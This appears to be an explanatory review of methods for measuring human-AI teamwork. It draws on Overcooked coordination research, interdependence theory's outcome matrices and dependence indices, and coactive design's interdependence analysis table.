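# Measuring whether an AI agent depends on and responds to its human collaborators

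## Background: why a shared reward does not show that a team works together

Researchers who study human-AI teams give a person and an AI system one task and usually score the pair by its result. That score doesn't show how the two produced the result. For example, two kitchens, each with a human cook and an AI cook, might fill five soup orders in the same time. In the first, the human sets onions on a counter and the AI cook picks them up on the other side, fills the pot and serves the soup. In the second, the AI cook fetches every onion and carries out every bowl while the human stands by the wall. Both teams earn the same score, so the score alone can't show that the human in the second kitchen contributed nothing.

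In this field, an agent is anything that observes a situation and chooses actions in it. Formal descriptions count the human as an agent too, but below, "agent" means the AI system except in general definitions. An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to either one next action or a probability for each possible action. In reinforcement learning, the method behind most game-playing agents, a program adjusts the policy by trial and error to collect more reward, a number that the task's designer assigns to events in the task.

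A shared task reward gives the whole team one number. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) starts from the general case, where each agent i has its own reward function Rᵢ, which takes the state of the world and everyone's actions and returns a number. The game is fully cooperative if R₁ = R₂ = … = R. Every agent then trains toward the same expected sum of R over time, usually with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

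R takes both parties' actions as input, but nothing in its definition requires both to affect the reward. If R gives 20 points for a bowl of soup, it gives them regardless of who carried the bowl. In *Certifying cooperation*, Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026) object that the label "cooperative" now describes the reward function rather than anything the agents do with each other. They argue that a high total does not distinguish between competent individual play, habits that work only with a copy of oneself, and real reliance on a teammate.

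### Overcooked and partners who have never met

The kitchens above come from the field's standard test, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked built by Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Its only objects are onions, dishes and soups. Two cooks move around a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps, tip the soup into a dish and serve it. Each served soup gives all players a reward of 20. A cook has six actions: moving in one of four directions, doing nothing, and "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front of the cook. There are five original layouts. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks keep bumping into each other, and Coordination Ring makes them travel round a loop without blocking the way. Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook an advantage at a different job. The other two,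 Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, matter most for what follows.

Carroll and colleagues wanted a game in which coordination is hard, because the best-known successes of game-playing AI came from competition. They illustrate the difference between competition and cooperation with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the AI plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the human blunders. In the cooperative tree, the AI counts on the human to make the best move and expects 8 points, but both get 1 when the human blunders. Unlike an opponent's mistake, which helps the AI, a partner's mistake hurts it, especially if the AI did not allow for one.

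The test spread quickly, and over 700 papers have used Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination, the problem of working with a partner one has never met, according to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Part of its appeal is that people can watch a game and see what went wrong, which is harder in Hanabi, a card game of hints that was the main alternative. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) agree in *OvercookedV2*, but they think the original game is a poor test of coordination with strangers. Each cook sees the whole kitchen, so neither has anything to tell the other, and they trace most failures with new partners to situations the agent never met in training. Their successor game hides some of the information.

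Zero-shot coordination needs its own methods because self-play, the obvious way to train a team, does not carry over to new partners. In self-play, an agent practises with copies of itself, and the copies can settle on any private code that works, which no outsider will know. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human would guess. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) set out the formal problem, in which agents train separately and must still cooperate when they first meet. A popular family of methods builds a population of simulated partners that differ in habits and skill, then trains the final agent with partners drawn from it. Researchers often check the result with cross-play, pairing agents from separate training runs as a cheap substitute for pairing them with people.

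In nearly all this work, researchers train the agent on the shared reward and also report that reward as the result. Carroll and colleagues explicitly use reward "as a proxy for coordination ability", reasoning that good coordination is essential to high scores in their game. How well reward measures coordination depends on the layout of the game's kitchen.

### Required and optional cooperation

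Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2016) distinguish problems that require cooperation from those where it is optional. *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning* (Zhang and Kambhampati, 2014) gives the definition. A problem is k-agent solvable if some k members of the team could solve it without the others. A solvable problem has required cooperation if it is not 1-agent solvable, meaning every working plan involves at least two agents. If one agent is enough, cooperation is optional ("non-required" in the literature), and adding agents matters only for efficiency, such as finishing sooner.

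Their delivery example shows that this depends on the task and on what each member can do. A parcel going to an address away from the airport in another city needs a plane to fly it there and a truck to take it to the address. A parcel that only has to cross town needs just the truck, so having a plane on the team makes no difference, even though the plane can do things the truck cannot.

*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to two of the Overcooked layouts. In Forced Coordination, a counter splits the room. One cook has the onions and dishes and the other has the pots and the serving window, so neither can serve a soup alone. A score of twenty points in this kitchen is good evidence that both cooks did something useful. In Counter Circuit, both cooks can reach everything by walking around a central counter. Passing onions across the counter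 saves steps, but a cook can also carry them around it. Five soups might come from a smooth passing routine, two cooks working side by side and ignoring each other, one cook working alone, or a human who has learned to steer around an agent that keeps getting in the way. Biswas and colleagues worry most about the last possibility, because a human who makes up for a poor partner raises the score that is supposed to expose that partner. They also found that reward and handovers diverged in recorded play.

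Even where a task requires cooperation, reward is weaker evidence of teamwork than it looks. It can indicate teamwork only if agents earn it for completing the whole task. Molinghen and colleagues study a grid world where one agent must block a laser so that another can pass, but where each agent also earns reward for reaching an exit individually. Agents can collect more of this individual reward without giving the help that full success requires. Even a game that rewards only finished soups leaves a second problem. An agent in Forced Coordination could repeatedly put out three onions and a dish, whatever happens on the far side of the counter, and a patient human could keep making soup from that supply. The score would correctly show that the soups needed both of them, but not whether the agent ever took any notice of the human.

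### Why training settles on working alone

Biswas and colleagues think training often fails to discover onion passing even when it is faster, and they point to the shadowed equilibrium problem from the learning literature. An equilibrium here is a pair of policies that neither party can improve on by changing alone. Two cooks who pass onions can be in equilibrium, but so can two cooks who each work alone, because if one starts leaving onions on the counter and the other doesn't collect them, the team's score falls.

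*Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems* (Fulda and Ventura, 2007) describes a mechanism called action shadowing. The reward depends on what both agents did, but a simple learner credits the reward only to its own action. An action that does very well with the right action from the partner and very badly with the wrong one therefore gets a mediocre average, and an action with modest rewards that never goes badly wrong can look better.

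Matignon and colleagues work through a standard example, the climbing game. Two players choose a, b or c at the same time, and both receive the number in the cell for their pair of choices.

| | Partner plays a | Partner plays b | Partner plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Play b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Play c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both to play a. But early in training the partner's choices are close to random, and against a partner who picks each option a third of the time, the average reward is −6.33 for a, −5.67 for b and 1.67 for c. Both players therefore drift to c. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes what happens next. When both are playing c, one player finds that b gives a slightly higher reward, the other follows, and they reach 7. They stay there because a player who then tries a alone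 gets −30.

Formally, an equilibrium is shadowed by another joint choice if some switch by a single player away from the equilibrium gives a lower reward than every such switch away from the other joint choice. The pair of a's is shadowed by the pair of c's because a player who switches from a can get −30, while a player who switches from c gets at least 0.

A gentler set of payoffs, from *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), is closer to those in a kitchen. Both cooks get 10 if they both do their part in a pass, 5 if they both work alone, and 1 if one tries to pass while the other works alone. If the partner does its part a fraction p of the time, trying to pass earns 1 + 9p on average and working alone earns 5 − 4p. Trying to pass therefore earns more only when p is above 4/13, or about 31%. Because there are many other things to do in a kitchen, two beginners acting at random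 will rarely complete a pass, so p starts low. Once both have learned to work alone, p is near zero, and trying to pass earns about 1 while working alone earns about 5.

It is less clear how much of this applies to Overcooked. Matignon and colleagues analyse learners that cannot observe each other's actions, whereas an Overcooked agent sees its partner, and a failed pass wastes a few steps but brings no large penalty. Fulda and Ventura list several ways to avoid a shadowed equilibrium, such as learning a separate value for each combination of actions or remembering only the best reward each action has brought. The shadowed equilibrium is therefore a plausible reason for solitary play in optional-cooperation kitchens, but it does not show that training must end that way.

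### Need, reaction and improvement

People who ask whether an agent "really cooperates" may have any of three questions in mind.

- Does the agent need the human? This is dependence: how far the agent's result gets worse if the human's contribution is missing or different, while the agent carries on as it does in the team.
- Does the agent react to the human? This is responsiveness: how far the agent's behaviour changes when the human's behaviour changes.
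- Does the human improve the result? This is contribution: how the team's result compares with what the agent would achieve if it had the whole job to itself from the start.

A team can have very different results for dependence, responsiveness and the human's contribution. Suppose a warehouse robot has two programs. In the solo program it fetches and packs items, and it finishes 40 orders an hour. In the team program it only fetches, leaving items on a bench for a human packer, and the pair finishes 36. The packer's contribution is therefore minus four orders an hour. While the team program is running, the packer moves to another bench and asks for the heavy items first, but the robot carries on exactly as before, so it is not responsive at all. The packer then leaves for lunch and nobody switches programs. Items pile up and no orders go out, so the robot depends totally on the packer. A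 shared reward for this team would be 36, which doesn't measure any of the three.

Cooperation in the warehouse is optional because the robot can do the whole job alone, but when it runs its team program, it cannot finish an order without help. Whether a particular policy depends on the other party is therefore a separate question from whether the task requires two parties.

Molinghen and colleagues point out that a low score on a measure of cooperation may mean either that the team failed to cooperate or that the task gave it no reason to. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about agents that ask for help less as they get more capable. They say this may be a correct division of labour, and that telling the difference takes some knowledge of how well the agent does alone. In the position paper *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech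 and colleagues (2026) want to keep tests of the agent alone but object to treating them as the whole of evaluation, because such tests don't measure how much more a person can achieve with the system.

### Agents that work in language

Most of the ideas above come from work on games, but many agents that people now work with are language models that write code, run programs and send messages. These agents are harder to measure, partly because the task can change as they work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RealCLI*, test agents that work through a command line, where the agent types instructions to a computer. Each of the 101 tasks has two versions. In the first, the agent gets the full specification at the start and works alone. In the second, a scripted user reveals the requirements gradually, corrects the agent, changes a constraint halfway through, and decides whether to authorise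 risky steps. Formally, the second version adds messages to the agent's possible actions and user messages to its observations. Liu and colleagues check the final state of the computer to see whether the task succeeded, and use the record of the exchange to score the collaboration separately.

Many jobs lack even that final check. *Kolab* (2026) covers professional work that has no reference answer, and *Alignment-Process-Outcome* (2026) adds that solution paths can vary too much for a single dimension to describe them well. Unlike a soup, which is either served or not, a market analysis can be better in one respect and worse in another, so a judge has to assess the results before anyone can measure whether they got worse without the human.

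Responsiveness is also harder to measure when an agent has no fixed list of actions. In Overcooked, an experimenter can restore a kitchen to an exact state, change which of six possible moves the partner makes, and see whether the agent's next move changes. With a language model, two messages may share no words but ask for the same thing, or differ only by the word "not" and ask for opposite things. The experimenter therefore has to decide which differences count as a change in behaviour before measuring responsiveness.

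The two kinds of agent have also begun to overlap. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) have language models write a game policy as code, test it against itself and revise it. These policies now lead on OvercookedV2 when paired with policies from separate runs. The language model is used only before the game starts. The finished policy is an ordinary program with a short list of moves, so an experimenter can test it like any other game-playing agent.

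## Decide which kind of dependence to measure

Much of the vocabulary social psychologists use to describe how two people depend on each other comes from interdependence theory. Thibaut and Kelley (1959) set out the theory in *The Social Psychology of Groups* to explain how people behave together. It starts from how each person can affect the other's outcomes, a term that covers rewards, payoffs, reinforcements and utilities. Kelley and Thibaut formalized the theory in a 1978 book, and Kelley and others published an atlas of social situations based on it in 2003.

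### The outcome matrix and its three components

The theory's basic tool is the outcome matrix, a table like the one for the climbing game, except that each cell can hold a separate number for each party. A shared task reward needs only one number per cell, but a table for two people deciding who will clean their flat needs two, because they may not care equally about a clean flat.

Here is an invented matrix for a kitchen in which the human can help by washing up. The numbers are points of shared reward.

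| Dishwashing kitchen | Human washes dishes | Human stands idle |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooks at full speed** | 10 | 8 |
| **Agent cooks at half speed** | 4 | 2 |

The average of the four cells is 6. The top row averages 9 and the bottom row 3, so the agent's choice moves the score 3 points up or down from the average. The columns average 7 and 5, so the human's choice moves it 1 point either way. Adding these effects to the average gives 6 + 3 + 1 = 10, the score in the top left cell. The other three cells also match, so the two effects account for all four scores.

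In another kitchen, the human can pass onions across a counter.

| Onion kitchen | Human passes onions | Human keeps out of the way |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent collects onions from the counter** | 10 | 2 |
| **Agent fetches its own onions** | 4 | 8 |

The average is again 6, and the human's choice again moves the score by 1. But both rows average 6, so the agent's choice has no effect on average. These effects predict 7 points for the top left cell, which is 3 too low. The prediction is also 3 too low for the bottom right cell, and 3 too high for the other two. These 3-point differences come from the combination of actions.

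From the agent's point of view, actor control is the effect of its own choice, partner control is the effect of the human's choice, and joint control is the effect of the combination. Older texts call these reflexive control, fate control and behaviour control. *After the Rupture*, which applies the same arithmetic to forgiveness between partners, compares actor and partner control to main effects in statistics, which makes joint control the interaction. Some authors report the whole gap between two averages (6 points for the agent in the dishwashing kitchen) instead of the distance from the overall average (3 points), but this doesn't change the ratios between components.

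Both kitchens have a fully shared reward, but the agent's best action depends on the human's only in the onion kitchen. In the dishwashing kitchen, the agent should cook at full speed whatever the human does. In the onion kitchen, collecting onions from the counter is 6 points better than fetching them if the human passes onions, and 6 points worse if the human doesn't.

Joint control does not always give the agent a reason to react to the human. If the agent's effect is a and the joint effect is j, moving from the bottom row to the top changes the score by 2(a + j) in the left column and 2(a − j) in the right. These changes have opposite signs only if |j| > |a|. If the top row pays 11 and 7 and the bottom row pays 3 and 3, the agent's effect is 3 and the joint effect is 1, so the top row is better whatever the human does.

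Partner control, however large, gives the agent no reason to react to the human. With the payoffs [12, 2; 10, 0], the human's effect is 5, the agent's is 1, and there is no joint effect. The agent's payoff depends mostly on the human, but the agent should always choose the top row, so it would gain nothing by watching what the human does.

### Degree of dependence, mutuality and power

To express a party's dependence as one number, interdependence theorists use the share of the squared effects that involves the other party:

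dependence = (partner² + joint²) / (actor² + partner² + joint²)

The result runs from 0, where the party completely controls its own outcome, to 1, where its choice has no effect except in combination with the other's. When the reward is shared, the agent's actor control is the human's partner control, and vice versa. In the dishwashing kitchen, the agent's dependence is therefore 1/10, or 0.1, and the human's is 9/10, or 0.9. In the onion kitchen, the agent's is 1.0 and the human's is 0.9.

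Mutuality is the extent to which dependence runs in both directions. It is high in the onion kitchen and low in the dishwashing kitchen. When the two parties share a reward, their dependence scores always add up to at least 1, because each party's score counts every effect on the reward that is not that party's own. If an agent does everything while the human's actions make no difference, the agent scores 0 and the human scores 1. A researcher who reports "high dependence" in such a team without naming the party could mislead readers about who depends on whom.

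In this theory, power is the ability to affect the quality of the other party's outcomes. *Power and Social Influence in Relationships* (Simpson, Farrell and colleagues, 2015) explains that the less dependent partner usually has more of it. By that definition, the agent has most of the power in the dishwashing kitchen. But it has no influence over what the human should do, since washing up is worth 2 points whatever the agent does. *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples* (Borden, 1983) warns that "control" in the theory refers only to changes in how satisfying an outcome is expected to be, not to anyone's ability to carry out an action. A human could therefore have a great deal of partner control over an agent's reward and still have no way to make the agent act differently.

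### Correspondence of interests

Two parties can depend on each other heavily and want the same thing, or depend on each other heavily and want opposite things. Kelley and Thibaut's index of correspondence separates these cases. Write A, P and J for the actor, partner and joint components, with a subscript for the party whose outcome they affect:

correspondence = 2(A₁P₂ + P₁A₂ + J₁J₂) / (A₁² + P₁² + J₁² + A₂² + P₂² + J₂²)

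Each product compares the effects of the same action, or combination of actions, on the two parties. The index is +1 if their outcomes rise and fall together, and −1 if one party's gain always equals the other's loss.

Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, apply the theory to departments in a company. In their example, a sales manager and a credit manager must each approve or reject an order. Each manager's own decision has an effect of 6 on that manager's outcome, and the other manager's decision has an effect of 3, so each manager's dependence is 9/45, or 0.2. If the customer is reliable, each manager wants both of them to approve, and correspondence is +0.8. If the customer is a doubtful credit risk, each wants the other to make the decision the other likes less, and correspondence is −0.8. Dependence is the same in both cases, so it doesn't measure conflict.

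For a fully shared reward that varies at all, the index is always +1, because each product multiplies a component by itself. But the index reflects only the reward the experimenter wrote down. The person in the kitchen may also want to learn to cook, or dislike being rushed, and the soup score includes neither. To find out whether the person's interests match the agent's reward, a researcher has to ask the person to rate each outcome and add those ratings to the matrix as a second set of numbers.

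### What a party can get elsewhere

How much someone needs a partner also depends on what they could get without that partner. Thibaut and Kelley call this the comparison level for alternatives. Schaefer and Kornienko, in *Comparison processes in social exchange networks*, distinguish it from the comparison level, the standard people use to judge whether a relationship is satisfying. Alternatives affect whether they stay committed. Someone can stay in an unhappy relationship because the alternatives are worse, or leave a happy one for something better. According to Simpson and colleagues, people with good alternatives tend to have more power in a relationship and are more likely to leave it, unless the partner offers something they can't get elsewhere.

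For an agent that can finish the task alone, the closest equivalent is its solo baseline, which the dependence index does not include. In the onion kitchen, the agent's dependence is 1.0 whether it would make 8 points alone or 12. If it would make 8, the best human help adds only 2 points, and if it would make 12, working as a pair is a loss, as it was for the warehouse robot.

An agent usually can't leave a collaboration the way a person with a good alternative can, but it can do something similar by bypassing the human and earning the score it would get alone. The human still receives that score because the reward is shared, whereas a person whose partner leaves loses whatever the partner was providing.

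The human also has an alternative, working alone, which can change over time. If people stop practising a job because an agent does it for them, their solo baseline falls. They then need the agent more, even if every cell of the matrix stays the same.

### The situation given and the situation acted on

People sometimes consider more than their own outcomes when they act, so Kelley and Thibaut distinguish between two matrices. The given matrix contains what each party would get from each pair of actions, based only on their own needs, skills and circumstances. The effective matrix contains the values they act on after weighing the other party's outcomes and the future of the relationship.

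Borden illustrates this with a couple whose flat needs cleaning. In the given matrix, the man is happiest if his partner cleans alone (+8) and unhappiest if he cleans alone (−6), while she is happiest if they clean together (+5). Correspondence is only 0.16. When each takes the other's feelings into account, correspondence rises to 0.61, and cleaning together becomes the best option for him too. Kelley thought such changes matter a great deal in close relationships because people learn from them whether their partner cares.

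In *Analyzing social situations for human–robot interaction*, Wagner and Arkin (2008) program this step into a robot. Before choosing an action, the robot can replace its own outcomes with its partner's (altruism), the sum of both (cooperation), or the difference between them (competition). It can also favour equal outcomes or choose the action with the best worst-case outcome.

With a fully shared reward, most of these changes do nothing useful. Swapping the two parties' payoffs leaves the matrix unchanged, adding them doubles every number without changing which action is best, and subtracting them leaves only zeros. A selfish agent and an altruistic one would therefore behave identically, so telling them apart requires a task where the human's payoffs differ from the agent's. Caution can still change what the agent does. In the onion kitchen, a cautious agent would fetch its own onions,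 because this guarantees 4 points while collecting from the counter guarantees only 2.

Kelley and Thibaut also recognise that timing can change the effective matrix. If the human puts an onion on the counter before the agent chooses, the agent chooses between 10 and 4 rather than facing all four cells. Since real kitchens run for hundreds of steps, an agent that can see its partner will often choose after its partner has acted.

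### Which ideas carry over to an AI agent

There are good reasons to apply the theory to agents. Thibaut and Kelley assume that people mostly don't repeat social behaviour unless something rewards it, and they deliberately take no position on what counts as a reward. That premise is debatable for people, but it comes close to describing how reinforcement learning works. Victor and Blackburn had already shown that the theory can apply to departments as well as individuals, although a manager still has to judge what each outcome is worth to a department. A written reward function gives exact numbers, whereas researchers who study couples have to rely on ratings, and Kelley and Thibaut admit that their arithmetic makes strong assumptions about the scale behind those ratings.

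Wagner and Arkin went furthest in applying the theory. In their simulation, an autonomous robot cleans up a toxic spill while a human operator steers another robot to rescue victims. In the independent version, each robot gets credit for its own work. In the dependent version, they get credit only if they choose the same job, for instance because victims have to be cleaned before anyone can move them. The autonomous robot breaks the matrix into its components, calculates dependence and correspondence, and uses them to decide how much weight to give its partner's outcomes. Over 30 trials of the dependent version, this robot and its partner rescued ten more victims than a pair whose autonomous robot maximised only its own outcome. In the independent version, the two strategies did equally well, as Wagner and Arkin had predicted.

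The experiment shows that a machine can use the theory to choose actions, but not that the theory describes what a machine wants or how it treats a person with interests. Wagner and Arkin chose the payoff formulas themselves, and Wagner operated the rescue robot by a fixed rule. Wagner and Arkin also assume that a method already exists for turning a real situation into a matrix, though this conversion is the hardest part for most agents. *Committing to interdependence* by Razin and Feigh (2021) extends the theory to trust between people and robots, which depends on what the person expects and risks as well as on the payoffs.

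Wagner and Arkin defend their assumption by arguing that the relation between cells often matters more than the exact values. This is true for choosing the best action, but not for measuring components. If we change the 10 in the dishwashing kitchen to 100, the cells keep the same order and cooking at full speed is still always best, but the joint effect jumps from 0 to 22.5. A designer who added a large bonus for finishing early could therefore make the measure show joint control without changing what either cook should do. Anyone who doesn't trust the scale of the reward should check whether the agent's best action changes with the human's, and rely less on the size of the joint effect.

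The choice of rows and columns matters just as much. Borden objects to comparing components from a matrix about whether to clean with those from a matrix about whether to see his film or hers, because the options differ in kind. In the onion kitchen, if the researcher replaces "keeps out of the way" with "passes onions slowly", the payoffs might be [10, 9; 4, 3]. The joint effect would disappear and the agent's dependence would drop from 1.0 to about 0.03, although the kitchen and the agent are the same. In Overcooked, the rows could be a cook's six possible moves or whole strategies such as "work alone", and the results could differ widely.

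A more basic objection is that an agent's reward may not be an outcome for the agent. After training, the policy usually runs without reward, and its learned behaviour may not match the reward in new situations. For a language model with a prompt such as "help the user finish this report", an evaluator has to choose a number for each cell, so the resulting "dependence" partly measures the evaluator's judgement.

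The three components, the dependence index, mutuality and the solo baseline apply well to AI agents, as long as readers remember that they describe a scoring rule and a set of options. Power applies only in the sense of an effect on the score. Correspondence is informative only if the human's side of the matrix contains the human's own interests. Satisfaction and commitment require a person. Inferring affection from a sacrifice does too, because an agent may give way only because its designer chose the altruistic rule.

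### Situation, behaviour or perception

Thibaut and Kelley distinguish the objective interdependence between people from how people perceive it and from what they actually do. Anyone measuring dependence has to choose among these three, because they can differ completely. For example, an agent in the onion kitchen might always fetch its own onions. Its best action depends entirely on the human's, but its behaviour doesn't depend on the human at all. The human may feel indispensable while passing onions that nobody collects, even though passing onions to this agent lowers the score from 8 to 4.

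Dependence in the situation is the easiest kind to study in advance, since a researcher can often work it out from the rules. It shows what a sensible pair would need from each other, but not what a particular agent does. Thibaut and Kelley still want to describe it first, because we need to know the actual situation to tell whether someone's perception of it is mistaken. We also need to know the situation to judge behaviour. An agent that cooks at full speed and ignores the human is doing the right thing in the dishwashing kitchen, but in the onion kitchen, an agent that always fetches its own onions wastes 6 points whenever the human passes them.

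Measuring behaviour usually requires an experiment. Thibaut and Kelley point out that in free interaction, each person's action is both a response to the other's last action and a stimulus for the next, so neither is clearly cause or effect. If an agent's and a human's behaviour keeps changing together, the record alone may not show which of them is adjusting to the other. This is easier to tell when the researcher controls what one of them does.

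Machia writes in *Interdependence, Interaction, and Close Relationships* that researchers increasingly think a person's perception of a situation may matter even more than the situation itself. Questionnaires such as the Situational Interdependence Scale are meant to measure that perception. But Simpson and colleagues doubt that people always know who has the power in their own relationships, and suspect that heavy use of self-reports has hidden some of what happens in them. Perception is the right thing to measure if the worry is that people will stop offering help because they feel ignored. To find out whether an agent actually ignores them, a researcher first has to check that the agent has something to gain by paying attention in that situation, and then measure its behaviour.

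## Map the dependencies that the task contains

Suppose a translator and an AI agent split the translation of 200 product descriptions evenly. The agent never looks at the translator's half, so it scores zero on any measure of responsiveness. This is a sensible way to work if the products have nothing in common, but not if they are parts of one machine and the same screw needs the same name throughout. Only someone who knows the task can tell whether the agent should have looked.

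If two cooks have two options each and you know the payoff for every combination, you can work out what they could usefully give each other with a few lines of arithmetic. Most jobs don't come with a table of payoffs, so researchers who study organisations and robots use rougher methods. They classify a job by how work moves between people, or they split it into steps and ask who needs whom at each one.

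### Four ways for work to flow

James Thompson's *Organizations in Action* (1967) distinguished pooled, sequential and reciprocal workflows, and Van de Ven and colleagues (1976) added a fourth, team workflow. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (Asiala, McCarthy and Huang, 2023) orders the four by increasing interdependence and uses them to compare test environments.

- **Pooled.** Each party works separately, and the result is the sum of their work, as in a call centre. A clerk and an AI agent who answer different customers' emails have a pooled workflow.
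- **Sequential.** Work passes in one direction, as on an assembly line. An agent transcribes interviews, and a journalist writes an article from the transcripts.
- **Reciprocal.** Each party's output becomes the other's input. A developer writes tests, an agent writes code that passes them, and the developer reads the code and adds tests for cases it misses.
- **Team**, or intensive. The parties diagnose and solve a problem together. An engineer and an agent trace a server failure while it is happening, and each follows up what the other has just found.

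Asiala and colleagues describe team workflow as an exchange in which any member can deal with any other. In a pair, that is the same as reciprocal workflow. *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, a study of human-robot teamwork, has definitions that work better for pairs. In reciprocal workflow the parties take turns, while in team workflow they act at the same time, sometimes on the same thing.

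The workflow affects what a low score means. In pooled work, an agent that ignores the human may be doing nothing wrong. In sequential work, the meaning depends on who goes first. For example, in Overcooked's Forced Coordination kitchen, an agent on the supply side can work without watching the other cook, but an agent on the cooking side can't start until supplies arrive. In reciprocal work, an agent that ignores what the human passes back is doing the job badly.

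Researchers can also ask the people who do a job how the work flows. Asiala and colleagues describe two scales that Arthur and colleagues developed in a military setting in 2005. On one, team members pick the diagram that most resembles their team's workflow. On the other, they rate from 1 to 5 how much each activity, such as aiming or moving into battle position, requires teammates for the best performance. Raters agreed closely (0.80 to 0.96) and gave higher ratings to tasks that the researchers had designed to be more interdependent. But the diagrams record how members think the work has to flow, which may differ from both how it actually flows and how it should.

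### A shared reward connects outcomes, not tasks

Organisational psychologists distinguish task interdependence, where members need each other's resources or actions to do the work, from outcome interdependence, where what each member gets depends on how the others perform. *Complex Problem Solving in Teams* gives the example of paying everyone according to the team's total, which creates outcome interdependence. A shared task reward likewise creates outcome interdependence but not task interdependence. If the translator and the agent share a bonus for finishing all 200 descriptions, each has a stake in the other's half, but neither needs the other's work to translate a sentence. Conversely, two workers on an assembly line need each other's output even if the factory pays them separately.

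*Complex Interdependence in Task-Performing Groups* (Saavedra, Earley and Van Dyne, 1993) reports a laboratory experiment in which 118 groups of three did a performance appraisal task. The experiment separately varied the workflow (one of the four), goals (individual or group) and feedback (individual or group), giving 16 combinations with about seven groups in each. The combination affected how effective groups thought their strategy was, and strategy and conflict within the group partly explained the effects on the amount and quality of their work. The same workflow can therefore have different results under different goals and feedback, so an evaluator should record all three.

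The largest body of evidence comes from *Structural interdependence in teams* (Courtright, Thurgood and colleagues, 2015), which combined 107 independent samples covering 7,563 teams. Task interdependence was related to performance mainly through how teams handled the work, including their planning, actions and confidence as a group. Outcome interdependence was related to performance mainly through relationships, such as how members treated each other and how cohesive the team was. Courtright and colleagues tested these routes with a path model, which checks whether a pattern of correlations fits a proposed chain of causes. The data fitted the proposed chain well, but other chains could also fit.

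These findings give little reason to expect a shared reward to make an AI agent cooperate. In human teams, joint rewards seem to work largely by bringing people closer together, and a reinforcement learner has no obvious counterpart. ScienceForWork's *Working together*, a summary of the meta-analysis, classes task and outcome interdependence as structural, meaning that they describe how an organisation sets up a team and don't guarantee that its members act interdependently.

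### Hard and soft dependencies

The four workflows describe a whole job, but an agent may need the human for one step and not for the next. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) developed a more detailed method for engineers who build robots to work with people. They begin with capacity, which is the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources a party needs to do an activity competently on its own. A robot that fetches a soda needs to know where the refrigerator is, plan a route, open the door, pick up the can and have enough battery left. If it lacks any of these, Johnson and colleagues call it dependent, even if nobody is there to help. Their "dependence" refers to what a party lacks, not to how much worse it does without a partner.

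A dependency is hard if the activity can't be done without help, and soft if help would only make it faster, better or more robust. For example, a teammate might offer soft help by warning someone to watch their step or mentioning that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams differ from good ones mostly in how well they handle soft dependencies, though they offer this as an observation, not a tested result. A task requires cooperation if every way of doing it contains a hard dependency between the parties. Soft dependencies matter more for detecting whether an agent bypasses its human collaborators, because the agent can ignore them and still finish the task.

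Working together also creates new dependencies. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to get around also needs a way to tell the dog where to go. A developer who leaves the testing to an agent saves time but needs to find out which tests it ran.

For two parties to manage these dependencies, Johnson and colleagues argue, they need three things from each other.

- **Observability:** each can see what matters about the other's status and about what the other knows of the task and its surroundings.
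- **Predictability:** each can rely on what the other will do when planning its own actions.
- **Directability:** each can change what the other does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

The aim is to have enough of each, since too much information can be as big a problem as too little. Twelve years later, *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) still cites these requirements as background to its study of office workers and AI.

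### The interdependence analysis table

Johnson and colleagues turn these ideas into a table, which an analyst fills in as follows.

1. Split the job into subtasks, and list the capacities that each one requires.
2. List the possible roles. For a pair, the agent can perform a subtask with the human in support, or the human can perform it with the agent in support.
3. Rate each performer. Green means it can do the subtask, yellow that it can but not with complete reliability, orange that it has some of the capacity but not enough, and red that it has none.
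4. Rate each supporter on a separate scale. Red means it can't help, orange that its help is necessary, yellow that it would make the work more reliable, and green that it would make the work more efficient.
5. Compare the ratings. Look for gaps that the other party can fill, unreliable work that it can back up, and abilities that overlap.
6. Choose which of these kinds of help to support, and work out what each party must see, foresee and control for the help to happen.

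A robot that Terrence Fong described in 2001 illustrates the last step. The robot could steer around obstacles but couldn't always tell whether it could drive through them. A human could often tell from a picture. The human therefore had to see the obstacle, the robot had to ask reliably before it went on, and the answer had to change what the robot did. Fong gave the human a handheld screen with a picture and a yes-or-no question. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself, so the dependency was soft.

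Johnson and several of his co-authors used the table in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. One job was to pick up a hose. Because of the delay, the operator could do almost nothing to help the robot balance, so the team put a lot of work into making it walk reliably. The operator could easily recognise the hose, so the team didn't program the robot to do it. Neither the operator nor the robot was fully reliable at positioning the hand, so the team let both try.

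The table also helped the team understand a failure. They had automated the grasp by recording a successful attempt and playing it back. But the robot couldn't check its own grip, and the playback gave the operator no chance to check it either. After many failures, they made the playback pause and show the operator each action before it happened. An operator who saw a mistake coming could still only abort and start again, so they then let the operator change, repeat or skip steps. In the five hose runs of the competition, they used 50 such recordings, half of them without intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered each time.

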